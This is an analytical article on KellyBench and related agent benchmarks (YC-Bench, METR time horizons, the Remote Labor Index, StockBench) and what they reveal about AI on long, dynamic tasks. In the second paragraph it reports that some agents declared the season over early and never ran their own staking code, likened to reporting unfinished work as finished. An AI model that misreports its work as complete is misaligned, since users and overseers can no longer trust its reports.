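Bettors as a group also can't profit by becoming more skilful. If they all improved, the odds would become more accurate and the bookmaker would still keep its margin. Accountants and engineers don't face this problem, because one person's good work doesn't make everyone else's less valuable.

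The losses are therefore poor evidence about most jobs, but some of the models' other failures are more relevant. Some KellyBench agents declared the season over too early or never ran their own staking code, mistakes that have nothing to do with the efficiency of the betting market. An employee who reported unfinished work as finished, or wrote a safety check and never ran it, would be a liability in any office. These failures also support Taylor's concern about long tasks more than the returns do, although the weaker models had the most serious breakdowns.

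### Did the models fail because the task was dynamic?

Every KellyBench run was long, noisy and changeable, and required the agent to beat a market, so the results can't show which of these features caused the losses.

Researchers could test whether the changing league or the length of the task caused the losses by varying one feature at a time. They could test the effect of change by simulating a league in which every team's strength stays constant, with the same margin and odds as accurate as the real ones. If the models lost just as much there, change would not be the main cause. They could test the effect of length by giving each agent a ready-made forecasting model and comparing the agent's mistakes in the first ten matchdays with those in the last ten. Grady and colleagues ran neither test. They say only that their examples suggest a possible gap between static training and dynamic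 use.

Results from other tests suggest that some of these failures can occur even when the world doesn't change. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, AI agents play a card game with fixed rules in which each player builds a deck. The benchmark sets aside 80% of their games for learning, which a sensible player would use to try many kinds of deck. The most basic choices alone allow 32 combinations, yet each model used its most-used combination in at least half of its learning games, and some never tried another. Newer models showed no clear tendency to explore more.

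*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues) tests models on a task about as long as KellyBench but without an efficient betting market. An agent runs a simulated start-up for a year, over hundreds of turns, choosing contracts and managing employees while the payroll grows. Some clients are adversarial, and early mistakes make later decisions harder. Only three of the 12 models, each run three times, consistently made a profit. This supports the view that most models struggle with long, dynamic tasks, but it also shows that some current models can profit over a year of connected decisions.

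### Is it a problem that training could fix?

Chengxi Taylor blames the models' failures partly on the industry's neglect of open-ended tasks. This explanation suits General Reasoning's business, but it is plausible. If it is right, models might improve quickly once laboratories train them on tasks like KellyBench. The failures would then be less reassuring to people worried about AI progress, because a lack of practice is easier to fix than a basic limit on what models can do.

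Taylor explained why training on long tasks is technically difficult. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and training makes the choices that led to a high score more likely. The longer the task, the harder it is to tell which choices led to the score, and the more the training signal varies by chance. Expensive computer chips may also sit idle while a run finishes. Training can start before all the runs are complete, which avoids some of the waiting, but the model then learns from actions taken by an older version of itself. Taylor said that, in General Reasoning's experience, a lag of up to eight training updates was normally acceptable, but a task lasting weeks could exceed that.

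One remedy is to train a second model, called a critic or value model, to estimate how well a run is going before it ends. The main model can then learn from those estimates without waiting for the final score, but biased estimates will train it toward the wrong behavior.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. KellyBench is not such a task, because a computer can calculate the reward exactly.

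However, an exact score can be a poor training signal if it depends heavily on luck. For the hypothetical bettor with 115 small bets, luck alone gave a season's return a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. A researcher would need about 460 independent seasons of each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new strategy earns 5 points more per season than the old one. KellyBench has three training seasons. Rerunning them thousands of times would give a model more practice with the tools, but the model could also memorize which teams won.

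### What newer tests show about long tasks

The most optimistic evidence comes from software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In a November 2026 report on how well AI models do AI research, METR finds that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

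The two people who tried KellyBench each had a week to build a forecasting model. If that meant 40 hours of work, the trend on software tasks would take models' time horizon from 27 hours to 40 in about two months. But a 40-hour horizon in software wouldn't mean a model could beat the betting odds, because time horizons vary greatly between subjects, as Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out. The same method applied to chess would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days, though they could do very little other professional work.

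METR has had to keep replacing its tasks as models improve. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks address part of Taylor's complaint, because they test whether a model can keep working towards a goal, but not the rest if the goal and the surrounding conditions stay fixed.

People have over-interpreted METR's results as they have KellyBench's, but in the opposite direction. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the graph of rising time horizons as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Both readings predict the future of nearly all office work from one kind of task.

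The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

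The index is the most direct evidence against taking comfort from KellyBench. Taylor's remark that AI does very badly on real-world tasks matched the index's first results, but it no longer describes the best model. A freelance project is still fairly static, since it has a brief and a finished product, and the agent doesn't have to manage a client for a year. But people earn their living from such projects, so AI can threaten white-collar work without mastering dynamic tasks.

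Tests in which AI has to make money remain much less encouraging. In Make Me a Million-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, all fifteen AI-run businesses lost money. This makes it harder to blame the KellyBench losses entirely on the efficiency of betting markets, since a business can succeed without out-forecasting a bookmaker. But new businesses run by people often lose money too, so the AI results need to be compared with those of human founders given the same budget and time.

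The right comparison also matters in trading tests. StockBench, which Chen, Yao and colleagues published in October 2025, has language models trade shares over several months. Most of the models struggled to do better than buying and holding the shares. That strategy makes money without skill in a rising market, so a profitable agent may have added nothing. The closest equivalent in KellyBench is to bet a penny on each matchday, which no model beat on average.

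KellyBench and StockBench both found that the models they tested seldom did better than a very simple strategy, which is a narrower conclusion than the press drew. Those models are now at least one generation old.
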